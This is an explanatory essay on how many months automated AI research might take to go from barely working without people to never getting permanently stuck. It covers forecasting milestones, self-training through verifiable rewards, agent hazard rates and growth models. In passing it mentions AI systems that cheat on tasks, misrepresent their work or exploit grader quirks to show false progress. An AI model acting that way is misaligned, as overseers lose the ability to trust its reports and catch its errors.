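# How many months automated AI research would take to go from barely capable to indefinitely competent without human help

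## The two ends of the interval being estimated

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper to run or safer. People used to do all of it themselves, and now do it with a great deal of help from AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reported that the leading companies expect to remove people from the process entirely in 2027 or 2028.

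The interval begins when AI systems can first advance AI research without human help, though they might do so very slowly and waste most of the computing power they use. It would end if their successors became able to continue indefinitely, without getting permanently stuck on any problem. The length of the interval is a separate question from when it begins. Someone who expects it to begin in 2027 and someone who expects it to begin in 2045 can agree that it will last no more than half a year. Its length matters because it is the time governments and companies would have to react between the first weak results and research that can continue indefinitely without people.

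### What the research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities. Researchers think of ideas and decide which ones deserve attention, such as whether a new technique might improve performance or what causes a model's odd behaviour. They design experiments, which involves writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They run the experiments, which can mean just starting a program if the experiment is small, but a large one requires spreading the computation over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas.

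The largest jobs are training runs, in which a model learns from data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a current run can take three months or more. Overseeing one requires rules of thumb and improvised repairs that people seldom write down in full.

Software can already complete one cycle of research. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), generates an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data, writes the manuscript and reviews it. It can start with or without code templates supplied by people. But a finished paper is weak evidence of progress, because a field advances only if later work builds on earlier work and someone or something catches errors in earlier results.

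For AI research to count as done without humans, Pistillo and colleagues require the absence of human direction, execution, review and authorization. Direction is the choice of which questions to investigate. Authorization is the approval of decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive training run. People still keep more control over both of these than over coding. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and search, makes a similar distinction on its five-level scale. A level 4 system plans and carries out work within objectives that humans set, while a level 5 system also finds the objectives. The paper includes level 5 as a reference point and does not claim that anyone has built such a system.

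Scales like these track how far people have withdrawn from the work, which differs from how able the systems are. Pistillo and colleagues count the process as complete only when AI agents (systems that act over many steps with little supervision) have both the capability and the authority to run everything, but only capability matters for estimating the duration. A company could keep a person signing off on training runs for years after that review had stopped improving anything, or it could remove people too early and see its research fail. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explicitly warns that the levels in its six-level scale do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. A fully autonomous system could be a poor scientist, which is roughly the condition at the start of the interval.

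### The near end: Cotra's test

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, proposed a way to locate the near end in a 2026 post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She imagines removing every human from a field and considers how much output would fall. In farming the loss would be 100%, just as in medieval times, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and everyone would starve. Cotra calls the point when the loss in a field first drops below 100% *adequacy*, because the machines can then make some progress unaided, however slow.

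She then imagines removing the machines. *Parity* is the point at which losing the AIs would slow a field more than losing all the humans. At parity, people may still be better at many important subtasks, but their labour as a whole matters less than the AIs' labour. *Supremacy* is the point at which removing the humans would speed the field up. Chess has reached this point, because a human partner adds only cost and delay to a chess program.

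A little notation keeps these apart. Let *B* be the rate of progress with both humans and AIs at work, *H* the rate with humans alone and *A* the rate with AIs alone. Then:

- adequacy is the point at which *A* first rises above zero;
- parity is the point at which *A* overtakes *H*;
- supremacy is the point at which *A* overtakes *B*.

Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. This means *A* is greater than 0.75 × *B*, which she places somewhat beyond parity. She admits the 25% is arbitrary.

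The *research speed-up*, which forecasters and companies often quote, is *B* divided by *H*, or how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. A speed-up of five would fit five years of progress into one. *A* cannot be inferred from the speed-up. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, which makes the speed-up in farming more than tenfold, but *A* in farming is zero. An AI company could likewise work ten times faster with AI than without it and still fall short of adequacy.

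In 2026, Cotra believed that AI research had not reached adequacy. She thought that if giant teams of agents replaced all the researchers and engineers, they would probably get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. A system or group of systems is *stuck* when it makes no further progress until a human steps in. She held this view loosely. Agents can already run for a long time, start other agents and leave notes for one another, and tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might push the frontier forward a bit over years. Neither guess was based on an experiment.

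Known weaknesses make her pessimistic guess reasonable. Chan and colleagues' paper on an intelligence explosion lists systems that cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and cannot finish some tasks at all; GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days. But one agent's failure on a problem does not stop a whole population of agents if another can find a way round it.

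Cotra concludes that it will also be hard to tell when AI systems reach adequacy. No company would hand over its research as soon as they might just manage without people, because its progress would collapse compared with what people and AIs achieve together. Anyone measuring the interval afterwards will therefore have to infer its starting date.

Her definition doesn't say how long the unaided progress has to last. She counts agents that stop making progress after three weeks as inadequate, though they would presumably have achieved something in that time, so she has some minimum duration in mind. If adequacy required agents never to stop, the interval would have zero length by definition. Asking how many months it lasts makes sense only if adequate systems can advance the field for a while and still get stuck later.

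### The far end: never stuck for good

*Indefinite competence* is the state in which AI systems doing AI research without humans eventually overcome every cognitive obstacle. The definition sets no minimum speed, so *A* may be tiny or even drop to zero for a time, as long as it recovers without human help.

Indefinite competence differs from supremacy, which compares speeds. Suppose a population of agents needs ten years to do what a human laboratory does in one, but eventually overcomes every obstacle. Those agents are indefinitely competent but have not reached parity. Suppose another population runs experiments far faster than people can, but cannot recognise when its own tests have stopped measuring anything useful. Removing the humans might well raise output for the first year, since they mostly slow the work down. After that, the research makes no progress until a person intervenes.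 These agents pass the test for supremacy over one year but may fail it over five.

The second case is more realistic than it looks. Cotra (2026) argued in *Self-sufficient AI* that agents still lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, even as they surpass human experts on one-off tasks. Such gaps can persist while agents' other abilities improve, and a single one might stop a research programme.

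A commenter on *Sparks of RSI?*, a forum post about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same), requires more at this end. The commenter would call a process recursive self-improvement only if it eventually went far beyond modern civilization. A population that never gets stuck would plausibly meet that requirement, though possibly after a very long time.

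No finite period of observation can confirm the claim that automated AI research is indefinitely competent, because research that has progressed without human help for ten years could still halt in the eleventh. A permanent halt would refute the claim, but it is hard to distinguish from a long pause.

### Thinking about AI, without the factories

The interval covers only cognitive work. Cotra includes physical work in a separate and much harder milestone, a *self-sufficient* AI population, which could go on making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to mine quartz, make chips, put up buildings and keep power plants running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gave a median of fifty. Much of their argument was about robot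 hands, repair costs and how quickly factories can expand, which don't affect whether AI systems can keep having useful ideas about AI.

The two of them also discussed a weaker milestone that separates thinking from physical labour, in which an AI system gives all the instructions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the manual jobs. Lee allowed that this might become possible a decade or more before robots could replace the people. But the thinking required still includes more than AI research. Lee asked how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if all their staff vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained, and thought the answer might be decades, because so much of the knowledge is in workers' heads. That knowledge concerns chip production, so acquiring it falls outside the interval, although acquiring the equivalent know-how for keeping a large training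 run going falls inside.

A shortage of chips does not count as getting stuck, because no amount of cleverness on the existing machines would supply more of them. Cotra expects that AI systems improving only their own software would eventually exhaust the possible gains and need more hardware. Software improvements are also what make an interval of months conceivable. A better AI system can go back to work on research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues point out, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

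### The milestones that estimates use instead

Since neither end is easy to observe, most published estimates measure between other points.

One common measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The model itself may take far less time or far more. METR publishes the best-known series, and Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) traces its 50% figure from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* adds the condition that the AI must finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would. Both versions measure success on separate tasks that people have chosen, so they don't show how long a group of agents could go on choosing its own tasks.

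Forecasting models tend to use milestones from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its *automated coder* marks the full automation of coding, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This applies Cotra's parity test to coding but not to the choice of experiments. In the earlier AI 2027 forecast, two forecasters guessed that the first *superhuman coder* would judge which experiments to run at least as well as a median researcher at a leading company, but AI 2027 left that out of the definition. The model's later milestone, *superintelligence*, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system would presumably get past any obstacle that human researchers can.

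An older claim, in Cotra and Piper's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, covers a different interval. It starts when a laboratory trains AI that can replace all its human employees and ends with vastly superhuman systems.

| From | To | Used by | Part of the interval covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Indefinite competence | | All of it |
| Adequacy | Parity | Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Begins at the near end; may finish before or after the far end |
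| Parity | Supremacy | Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | A later part, time beyond the far end, or some of both |
| Automated coder | Superintelligence | AI Futures Project | May begin before or after the near end; probably finishes beyond the far end |
| AI able to replace a laboratory's staff | Vastly superhuman systems | Cotra and Piper | Probably begins well after the near end; probably finishes beyond the far end |
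| 50% success at a given task length | 80% success at the same length | METR's data | Neither end; growing reliability on set tasks |

Estimates for different rows can seem to conflict when they don't. Cotra's 2026 guesses add up to about three years from adequacy to supremacy, while she and Kelsey Piper had earlier written of reaching vastly superhuman systems in under a year. The shorter estimate excludes the time before AI can replace the staff, so she could hold both views. Cotra also warns that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple their median forecast for its arrival.

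An estimate in one row also can't be converted into another by taking a proportional share. Cotra expects parity to give AI research the equivalent of millions of researchers where it now has thousands, so a month after parity would bring much more progress than a month before it. An estimate for one stretch does set an upper bound on any shorter stretch within it. If the automated coder arrives before adequacy, and superintelligence after indefinite competence, then the time from the automated coder to superintelligence is an upper bound on the interval. If the automated coder arrives after adequacy, the bound fails, because the estimate leaves out the slow early months between adequacy and the automated coder.

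## Why systems might stop getting stuck within months

Anyone who expects the interval to last only months has to explain why AI systems that get stuck at first would so soon stop getting stuck. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the forum LessWrong, developed one explanation in comments he wrote between 2024 and 2026. Put in order, his argument runs:

1. An AI system doing research gets stuck where the next piece of work needs a skill that the system lacks.
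2. If the system can train the missing skill into itself or its successor, it stays stuck only for as long as the training takes.
3. AI systems work much faster than people, and many copies can work in parallel, so they can find and fill such gaps faster than human researchers do.
4. The gaps that remain when AI systems can first do research alone would therefore close quickly.

Few people dispute that AI systems are fast and easy to copy. Most of the disagreement is about whether a system could train any missing skill into itself. To stop getting stuck within months, systems would also have to close skill gaps faster than new ones open. This isn't guaranteed, because better systems take on harder research, which may require skills that earlier research didn't.

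### From fast researchers to self-training

An early version of the argument appeared in a 2024 LessWrong exchange between Nesov and Nathan Helm-Burger. Both thought that making language models larger might be enough to produce agents barely able to help with AI research. Helm-Burger expected large numbers of these mediocre agents to search for better algorithms, which someone would then use to train a new model that was better at the search. He thought this cycle could repeat quickly, over a few months or years, until it produced artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) and later superintelligence. Nesov estimated that the agents would work at about a hundred times human speed, before counting the copies working in parallel, so he expected decades of work on software and theory to take years.

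Neither of them explained why the rounds should keep succeeding. Helm-Burger believed that researchers had missed large improvements, but he wouldn't publish his evidence because it might help people build more capable AI. A commenter who agreed argued that there should be a lot left to improve, because a person takes in about a billion *tokens* (the fragments of words that language models read and write) while growing up, and leading models need orders of magnitude more. Nesov was less sure that this mattered, since a method that used less data might still need as much computing power.

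After OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, Nesov lowered his estimate of how capable the first self-improving system would have to be. Evolution and parents both produce human minds without understanding how they work. The system might therefore only need to be a competent engineer that could try variations on an AI design and keep the ones that worked, even if it never had an original idea. One reply was that such improvement could be fast but still level off, perhaps only in some abilities.

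By 2026 the mechanism Nesov had in mind was *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A company gives a model tasks whose answers a program can check, lets it attempt each task several times, and adjusts it to make the successful kind of attempt more likely. Nesov thinks only this method currently gives language models a wide range of deep skills. In his replies to *Sparks of RSI?*, he doubted that the various ways of adapting a model after its release could teach it to play good chess or become fluent in a new area of mathematics.

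People still do much of the work that RLVR requires. They notice what a model is bad at, write tasks that exercise the skill, build the software that checks the answers, and fix the training when it goes wrong. Nesov proposes that models could learn to do all of this, because preparing training tasks is also a skill that RLVR might be able to teach.

Nesov illustrates the process with a textbook. A system working through one will meet passages it can't yet understand. It turns each difficulty into a task with a checkable answer and trains on it. It can then follow more of the book and identify new difficulties. At each stage it only has to be able to pose a problem, which takes less knowledge than solving one. Nesov thinks this could continue indefinitely, and that it might make up for abilities that models now lack, such as learning on the job. He compares the result to the human computers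 of the seventeenth century, who did by hand what a better method would do far more efficiently.

How much this shortens the interval depends on how AI systems become adequate. If they do so by automating RLVR, they can repair many of their own gaps from the start, and the interval could be short. But agents like the ones Cotra imagined, which advance the field over years with terrible code, might be adequate long before they can retrain themselves. The interval would then include the time it takes them to gain that ability.

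*Sparks of RSI?* supports a short interval by comparing the process to lighting a fire with ancient tools. Getting a first spark can be the hardest step, turning it into an ember is the next hardest, and everything after that gets easier. Nesov replied that most sparks go out, and that he expects trouble from the ones that can lead to new skills as deep as those RLVR now provides. The comparison assumes that research by AIs feeds on itself as a fire does, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

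### A billion training tasks

Nesov worked out how much self-training a company could afford with the computing power available in 2026 and 2027:

- One gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $12bn a year, so three months cost $3bn.
- A million tokens of output from a large model may cost its provider $10, so $3bn buys 300 trillion tokens.
- One attempt at a task might take 20,000 tokens. The model makes sixteen attempts, so that some go better than others, which comes to roughly 300,000 tokens per task.
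- Dividing 300 trillion by 300,000 gives a billion tasks.

People could not write a billion tasks themselves. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes the training environments that the company Mechanize builds. Each takes one engineer a week and fixes a single failure observed in a leading model. Even if every environment supplied a thousand different tasks, a billion tasks would take a million weeks of engineering, or about 20,000 working years. By Nesov's figures, the computing for each task costs about $3. Human labour is therefore the scarce input, and automation would replace it.

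The total depends heavily on the length of an attempt. Twenty thousand tokens is enough for a hard mathematics problem but short for a piece of research. If an attempt took a million tokens, the same budget would cover about 19 million tasks. Nesov also counts only the tokens the model produces while attempting the tasks. He leaves out the computing needed to write the tasks, run any experiments they involve, and update the model afterwards.

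A company could afford a billion tasks, but it might not benefit from that many. Nesov says only that so many distinct tasks would probably be useful, mainly because they might even out the patchy abilities that RLVR now produces. Experience so far is mildly discouraging. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* says that scaling up reinforcement learning probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the earlier trend, but not massively so. Automated task-writing could do better than human task-writing, but more tasks alone don't guarantee a jump in progress.

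One round of self-improvement might also last about three months, the figure used in the calculation. Nesov expects companies to automate RLVR first in training the next version of a model, where they already use it, because making it work inside a released product would be much harder. If each version needed three months of training, two rounds would take half a year and ten rounds two and a half years. The process would take months rather than years only if a few rounds closed most of the gaps, and Nesov doesn't estimate how many rounds that would take.

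### Easy gains first, then a wait

Nesov has come to suspect that AI systems which automate routine AI research might not bring superintelligence much closer. At any given level of computing power, some algorithmic improvements are fairly easy to find, and AIs might find in months what would take people years. After that they might have to wait for more computing power, which the supply of chipmaking machines limits, or for breakthroughs that could take them about as many years as they would take people. His reason is that RLVR may not be able to teach the skills behind such breakthroughs, since people have made little progress in using it that way.

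Breakthroughs of this size are rare. Redwood Research counts perhaps two massive breaks from trend in about twenty years: deep learning at substantial scale and, less certainly, scaling up generative pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text.

Such a wait wouldn't necessarily lengthen the interval, because AIs that are short of chips or need five years to make a breakthrough don't count as stuck. The interval could end after a few months even if the AIs then advanced no faster than people for years. But if they lacked a skill that the breakthrough required and couldn't train it, they would be stuck, however productive their first few months had been.

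Nesov has also argued in the other direction. He expects AIs that no longer depend on human thinking to accumulate inventions quickly, like a scientific literature written at many times the usual speed, and some of those inventions might remove whatever weaknesses still slowed the AIs down. He allows that the process may start slowly. The mechanism did not make him expect AGI sooner. In *Sparks of RSI?* he kept his median date at 2032 or 2033 and put most of the probability on unknown breakthroughs and unexpected results of scaling. His argument is better read as an account of how the interval could last months than as a forecast that it will.

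### How recovery changes the odds

How long a research programme survives depends heavily on how often the system escapes from traps, which are states it can't leave by carrying on as before. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2% of steps lead into a trap and the system escapes from 90% of traps. Each step then has a 0.2% chance of ending the programme for good (2% × 10%). The chance of surviving *n* steps is 0.998 to the power *n*, which drops to one half at about 350 steps.

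| Share of traps escaped | Chance that a step ends the programme | 50% horizon in steps | The same at one step an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | about 350 | two weeks |
| 99% | 0.02% | about 3,500 | five months |
| 99.9% | 0.002% | about 35,000 | four years |

The system falls into traps equally often in every row. Raising the escape rate from 90% to 99.9% makes the programme last a hundred times as long. If a few months of training achieved this, agents that can work alone for a fortnight would become able to work alone for years.

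None of the systems in the table is indefinitely competent, though. The *hazard* is the rate at which a system that is still going gets permanently stuck. If the hazard stays constant, however small, the system always gets stuck eventually. Self-training could make the hazard decline, since each escape could leave the system with a new skill. The system could then keep making progress indefinitely, but only if the hazard declines fast enough.

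Suppose that after *t* months the hazard per month is *a*/(1 + *t*)^*b*, where *a* is its starting value and *b* sets how steeply it falls. If *b* is greater than 1, the total hazard over all future time is *a*/(*b* − 1), and the chance of never getting stuck is *e*^(−*a*/(*b* − 1)). With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, that chance is *e*^(−0.5), or 61%. If *b* is 1 or less, the total grows without limit, so the system is certain to get stuck eventually even though its hazard keeps falling.

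Most of the risk of getting stuck in the 61% case comes early. A system that has lasted nine months has a 95% chance of never getting stuck, and one that has lasted 49 months has a 99% chance. Under this pattern the interval has no sharp end, and its length depends on the chance required. Requiring 99% instead of 95% adds more than three years to the interval for the same system.

### What agents' failure rates show

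Measurements of real agents first suggested a constant hazard. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) reanalysed METR's results on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. He found that he could explain agents' lower success on longer tasks by giving each model a fixed chance of failing for every minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent then has a half-life. If its half-life is one day, it has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person one day and a 25% chance of completing one that would take two. Ord took the pattern as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

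If an agent has a constant hazard, meaning it is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, it succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. METR's 50% horizon was doubling every seven months when Ord wrote. At that pace, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. Faster doubling would shorten the wait in proportion.

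People's success rate seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6% at twelve hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the figure might just reflect a mixture of more and less able people.

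He changed his mind about agents in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that let the hazard change during a task, in proportion to *t* to the power *k* − 1. A *k* of 1 means a constant hazard, and a *k* below 1 means a declining one. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant hazard would succeed about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for an agent with a *k* of 0.6 and about 20% for a person with a *k* of 0.37.

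Even these declines are too slow to give any chance of never getting stuck. The hazard would have to fall more steeply than *t* to the power −1, but it falls as *t* to the power −0.4 for agents and −0.63 for people. Since human research has not come to a halt despite this, success rates on single tasks are a poor guide to how a whole population does over years. Ord also observed that *k* hardly changed as models improved, which is a bigger problem for the argument about self-training. Newer models failed less often at every stage of a task, but their hazard didn't fall any faster as the task went on.

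It isn't clear that the hazard declines at all. Zhao (2026) explains in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves would look the same if every task had a constant hazard and some tasks were harder per minute than others. Successes on long tasks would then come mostly from the easier ones, and the average curve would flatten as if the hazard were falling. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulty, the usual fit gave a *k* of 0.53, below the value that persuaded Ord.

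Zhao's own test uses repeated runs to find how long a task must be for a single attempt to succeed as often as two separate attempts at one-hour tasks both succeed. If the hazard is constant, the answer is two hours. If the hazard declines, the answer is longer, because the second hour of a long task is safer than the first. If it rises, the answer is shorter. Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data and found no clear sign of a declining hazard for any model. In the older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer release, three of the five leading models that Zhao could test on runs launched at different times showed a rise, but none of ten models did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

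These results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. An apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. To find out, someone would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths. Zhao is the sole author of the preprint and used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code.

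Two other papers examined how failures develop during a task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models a simulated test of patience, in which they had to wait about twenty minutes without eating, and tracked the hazard minute by minute. It stayed nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini, peaked in the first two or three minutes for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and rose again near the end for Llama-3.1-8B. These are small or older models doing something very different from research, but their differences make it unlikely that a single law fits all agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failures on three agent benchmarks by hand and estimated that in 20%, 33% and 48% of them, respectively, the agent had kept repeating an earlier mistake until the attempt failed. Deciding which step went wrong was partly subjective, but repeating mistakes in this way would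 make the hazard rise.

Engineers can help a model recover from failed attempts without giving it any new skill. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, saved checkpoints of an agent's memory and working environment, so that it could return to an earlier point with information from the failed attempt. This made several models more successful on long engineering assignments. *ReflectPO* (2026) trains agents to reflect and recover, and it cites evidence that agents are worse at detecting and correcting their own errors than at recognising other people's. A more pessimistic forum post, *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current ai progress models*, says that models asked to reconsider a mistake often just repeat it, and that having agents check one another doesn't reliably help.

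Repeated attempts would solve the problem if they were independent. An agent that escapes 90% of traps would escape 99.9% with three independent tries at each, enough to move from the top row of the table to the bottom. But copies of one model tend to succeed and fail together. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. When every copy lacks the same skill, trying again helps little, and the important step is to train the model in that skill.

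These measurements come from agents that could not retrain themselves when they failed, so they don't measure how far self-training would lower the hazard. They also leave unclear whether agents' hazards now fall, stay level or rise during a task. For a system never to get stuck, its hazard would have to fall faster than even the decline that Ord accepted.

### Skills that no program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a program that can distinguish good answers from bad ones. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forum post, predicts that reinforcement learning won't generalise meaningfully beyond areas where checking is easy, and so won't set off rapid self-improvement where checking is hard. AI research includes both kinds of work. A program can check within minutes whether code runs faster, but it can't easily check whether a research direction was worth a year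 of computing power, because the result comes late and nobody runs the alternative for comparison.

A commenter doubted that building good training tasks could be one general skill that a model learns once and applies everywhere. Building them takes a detailed understanding of the subject, and it includes noticing when a model has learned to score well by exploiting a quirk of the task, so that the skill won't carry over to real work. Nesov answered with the textbook example, in which the system needs to understand only the next problem well enough to pose it. That answer is good where solutions are easy to recognise once found, as in much of mathematics and programming, but weaker where a system could train on a problem it posed and learn the wrong lesson without noticing. Nesov raises the possibility that a large enough volume of work could compensate for poor judgement about what to study.

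In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed goes further, arguing that AIs confined to a data centre would run out of useful things to practise. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) He says models get good at what they practise, but the data they would need for most kinds of work doesn't exist. The internet is full of advice on negotiating and running companies but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing either, and learning more from each example doesn't help a model when there are no examples. Simulation wouldn't help much, because the AIs couldn't tell whether they had correctly simulated a skill they had never mastered. Some of the missing information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until people make choices in a real market.

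Reed argues against superintelligence arriving rapidly in *every* field, a much stronger outcome than indefinite competence at AI research. He also names coding as the great exception, because the text in the training data is the work itself. AI research shares some of that advantage, since its experiments run on computers and a data centre can supply real results as well as simulated ones. Taking humans out of the research wouldn't cut it off from the world, because the company's customers could keep using its models and generating data.

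Two of Reed's points still apply. The people who maintain the software projects used in SWE-bench, a programming test, would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. AIs that trained their successors against such graders could record steady progress without any real gain in ability, and removing the people would remove a check that now exposes the difference. To invent an excellent method for learning on the job, which they could then use outside the data centre, automated researchers would also need a varied set of real problems on which to compare candidate methods. Reed doubts they would have such a set. If he is right, the research would have to wait for experience from outside, which might add months or years to the interval even if no single obstacle were permanent.

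### Learning and inventing without people

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) finds it very implausible that automated AI researchers without the basic learning abilities of a child would discover how to learn well, however many of them there were. He notes that people have worked on this problem for most of a century.

Patel also cites as evidence the money AI companies spend on training environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argues that most of this spending would be a waste if the companies expected to automate their best researchers soon and have those automated researchers solve learning. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because a company needs products to sell in the meantime. He also grants that it makes sense to train a common skill once and share it among all copies of a model.

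His more telling example involves a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook case for training an image classifier. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a new training process for each small part of their job, which differs between laboratories and from day to day. That objection is strong as long as people have to build the training processes, but automated RLVR is a proposal to have AIs build them. On Nesov's figures, the computing for a thousand such tasks would cost about $3,000. The dispute is therefore over whether AIs can construct training for a skill that nobody has prepared them for. Nesov denies that they would first need to be good learners in the human sense, since evolution produced good learners without being able to think. But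 evolution took an extremely long time, so the comparison is better evidence that such a process could work than that it would be quick.

Patel expects learning on the job to improve gradually. He thought companies would probably release a first version in 2026, and that human-level ability would take perhaps another five to ten years. If an early version were enough to make AI research adequate, but systems needed something close to human-level ability to avoid getting stuck permanently, the interval could last for years. However, his estimate assumes progress at roughly the usual pace, and a proponent of the short interval would answer that automated research would speed up progress.

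Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic objection. He believes a language model can use a set of concepts fluently only if its training data contained many examples of almost all of them being used properly. If so, agents that invented a new field could not rely on notes to share it, because none of them could work well with a large body of concepts that appeared only there. Byrnes concludes that language models with very long memories, sealed in a box for the equivalent of a hundred years, could not do what a country of human geniuses would do without changing their *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

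Automated RLVR does change the weights, so the limits of note-taking don't rule it out. But Byrnes also believes that a closed system of language models can't invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights, though he said this in passing and didn't fully defend it. When someone cited a recent AI system for mathematics as evidence against this, he answered that it had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed. Nesov suggests that new concepts might emerge over many rounds, with each round's reasoning used to write the tasks for the next, but he hasn't shown that they would.

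Experiments could do for AI research some of what Lean did in that example. AIs with enough computing power can try a new training method on a small model first and see whether the result is better. Byrnes's objection is stronger for ideas that become useful only after years of further work, since early experiments would give AIs little reason to keep them.

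## What growth models say about the duration

If AI systems can repair their own weaknesses, the length of the interval depends partly on whether each round of improvement takes more or less time than the one before. Economists have studied a similar problem in technology generally, where discoveries help researchers but also leave fewer easy ones to make. Several researchers have adapted economists' growth models to AI.

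The simplest growth model holds hardware fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) suppose that the supply of chips stops growing once AI systems can replace any remote worker in AI research. Only software can then improve, including training methods, model designs, data and the tools around a model. They call the result a software intelligence explosion if progress still keeps accelerating, and a fizzle if it slows down.

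### How one doubling affects the next

Their toy example measures progress in papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power an AI needs, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If each halving takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half. The third takes a little over a month. Each round lasts three-quarters as long as the previous one, so the total stays under eight months however many rounds there are.

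If the second halving takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the rounds last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time.

The general version depends on *r*, the *returns to software research*, which is the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software capability here means how much research the AIs can do on the fixed set of chips. It doubles if the chips can run twice as many copies, or if better copies do as much as twice the number of old ones would. How long each doubling takes follows in a few steps:

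- Software capability grows in proportion to *E*^*r*, where *E* is all the research effort anyone has ever put in.
- To double capability, *E* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
- Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
- The AIs work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling.
- Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the previous one.

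When *r* is 1, all doublings take the same time. They get shorter when *r* is above 1 and longer when it is below 1. The table shows the total time if the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | 3 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.2 months | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.7 months | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
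| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.2 months | 53 months | 91 years |

Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as capable, take from about three months to more than four years, depending on *r*. *r* hardly affects the total for three doublings. Every time in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings at an *r* of 1.2 take a little over three years.

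The calculation assumes that ten AIs working for a month achieve as much as one AI working for ten months. In practice, the ten would duplicate some of each other's work. Eth and Davidson note that allowing for this would bring the results for high and low values of *r* closer to the results for *r* = 1.

### The missing number of doublings

Nobody has measured how many doublings separate adequacy from indefinite competence, and ten is just a convenient number for an example. Without that measurement, even perfect estimates of *r* and the starting speed wouldn't give a duration.

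Doublings may not be a good unit for this distance. Running a thousand times as many copies of a model counts as ten doublings, but the extra copies don't help if they all lack the same skill. A new training method that let systems learn on the job might count as only one or two doublings, yet remove most of the remaining obstacles.

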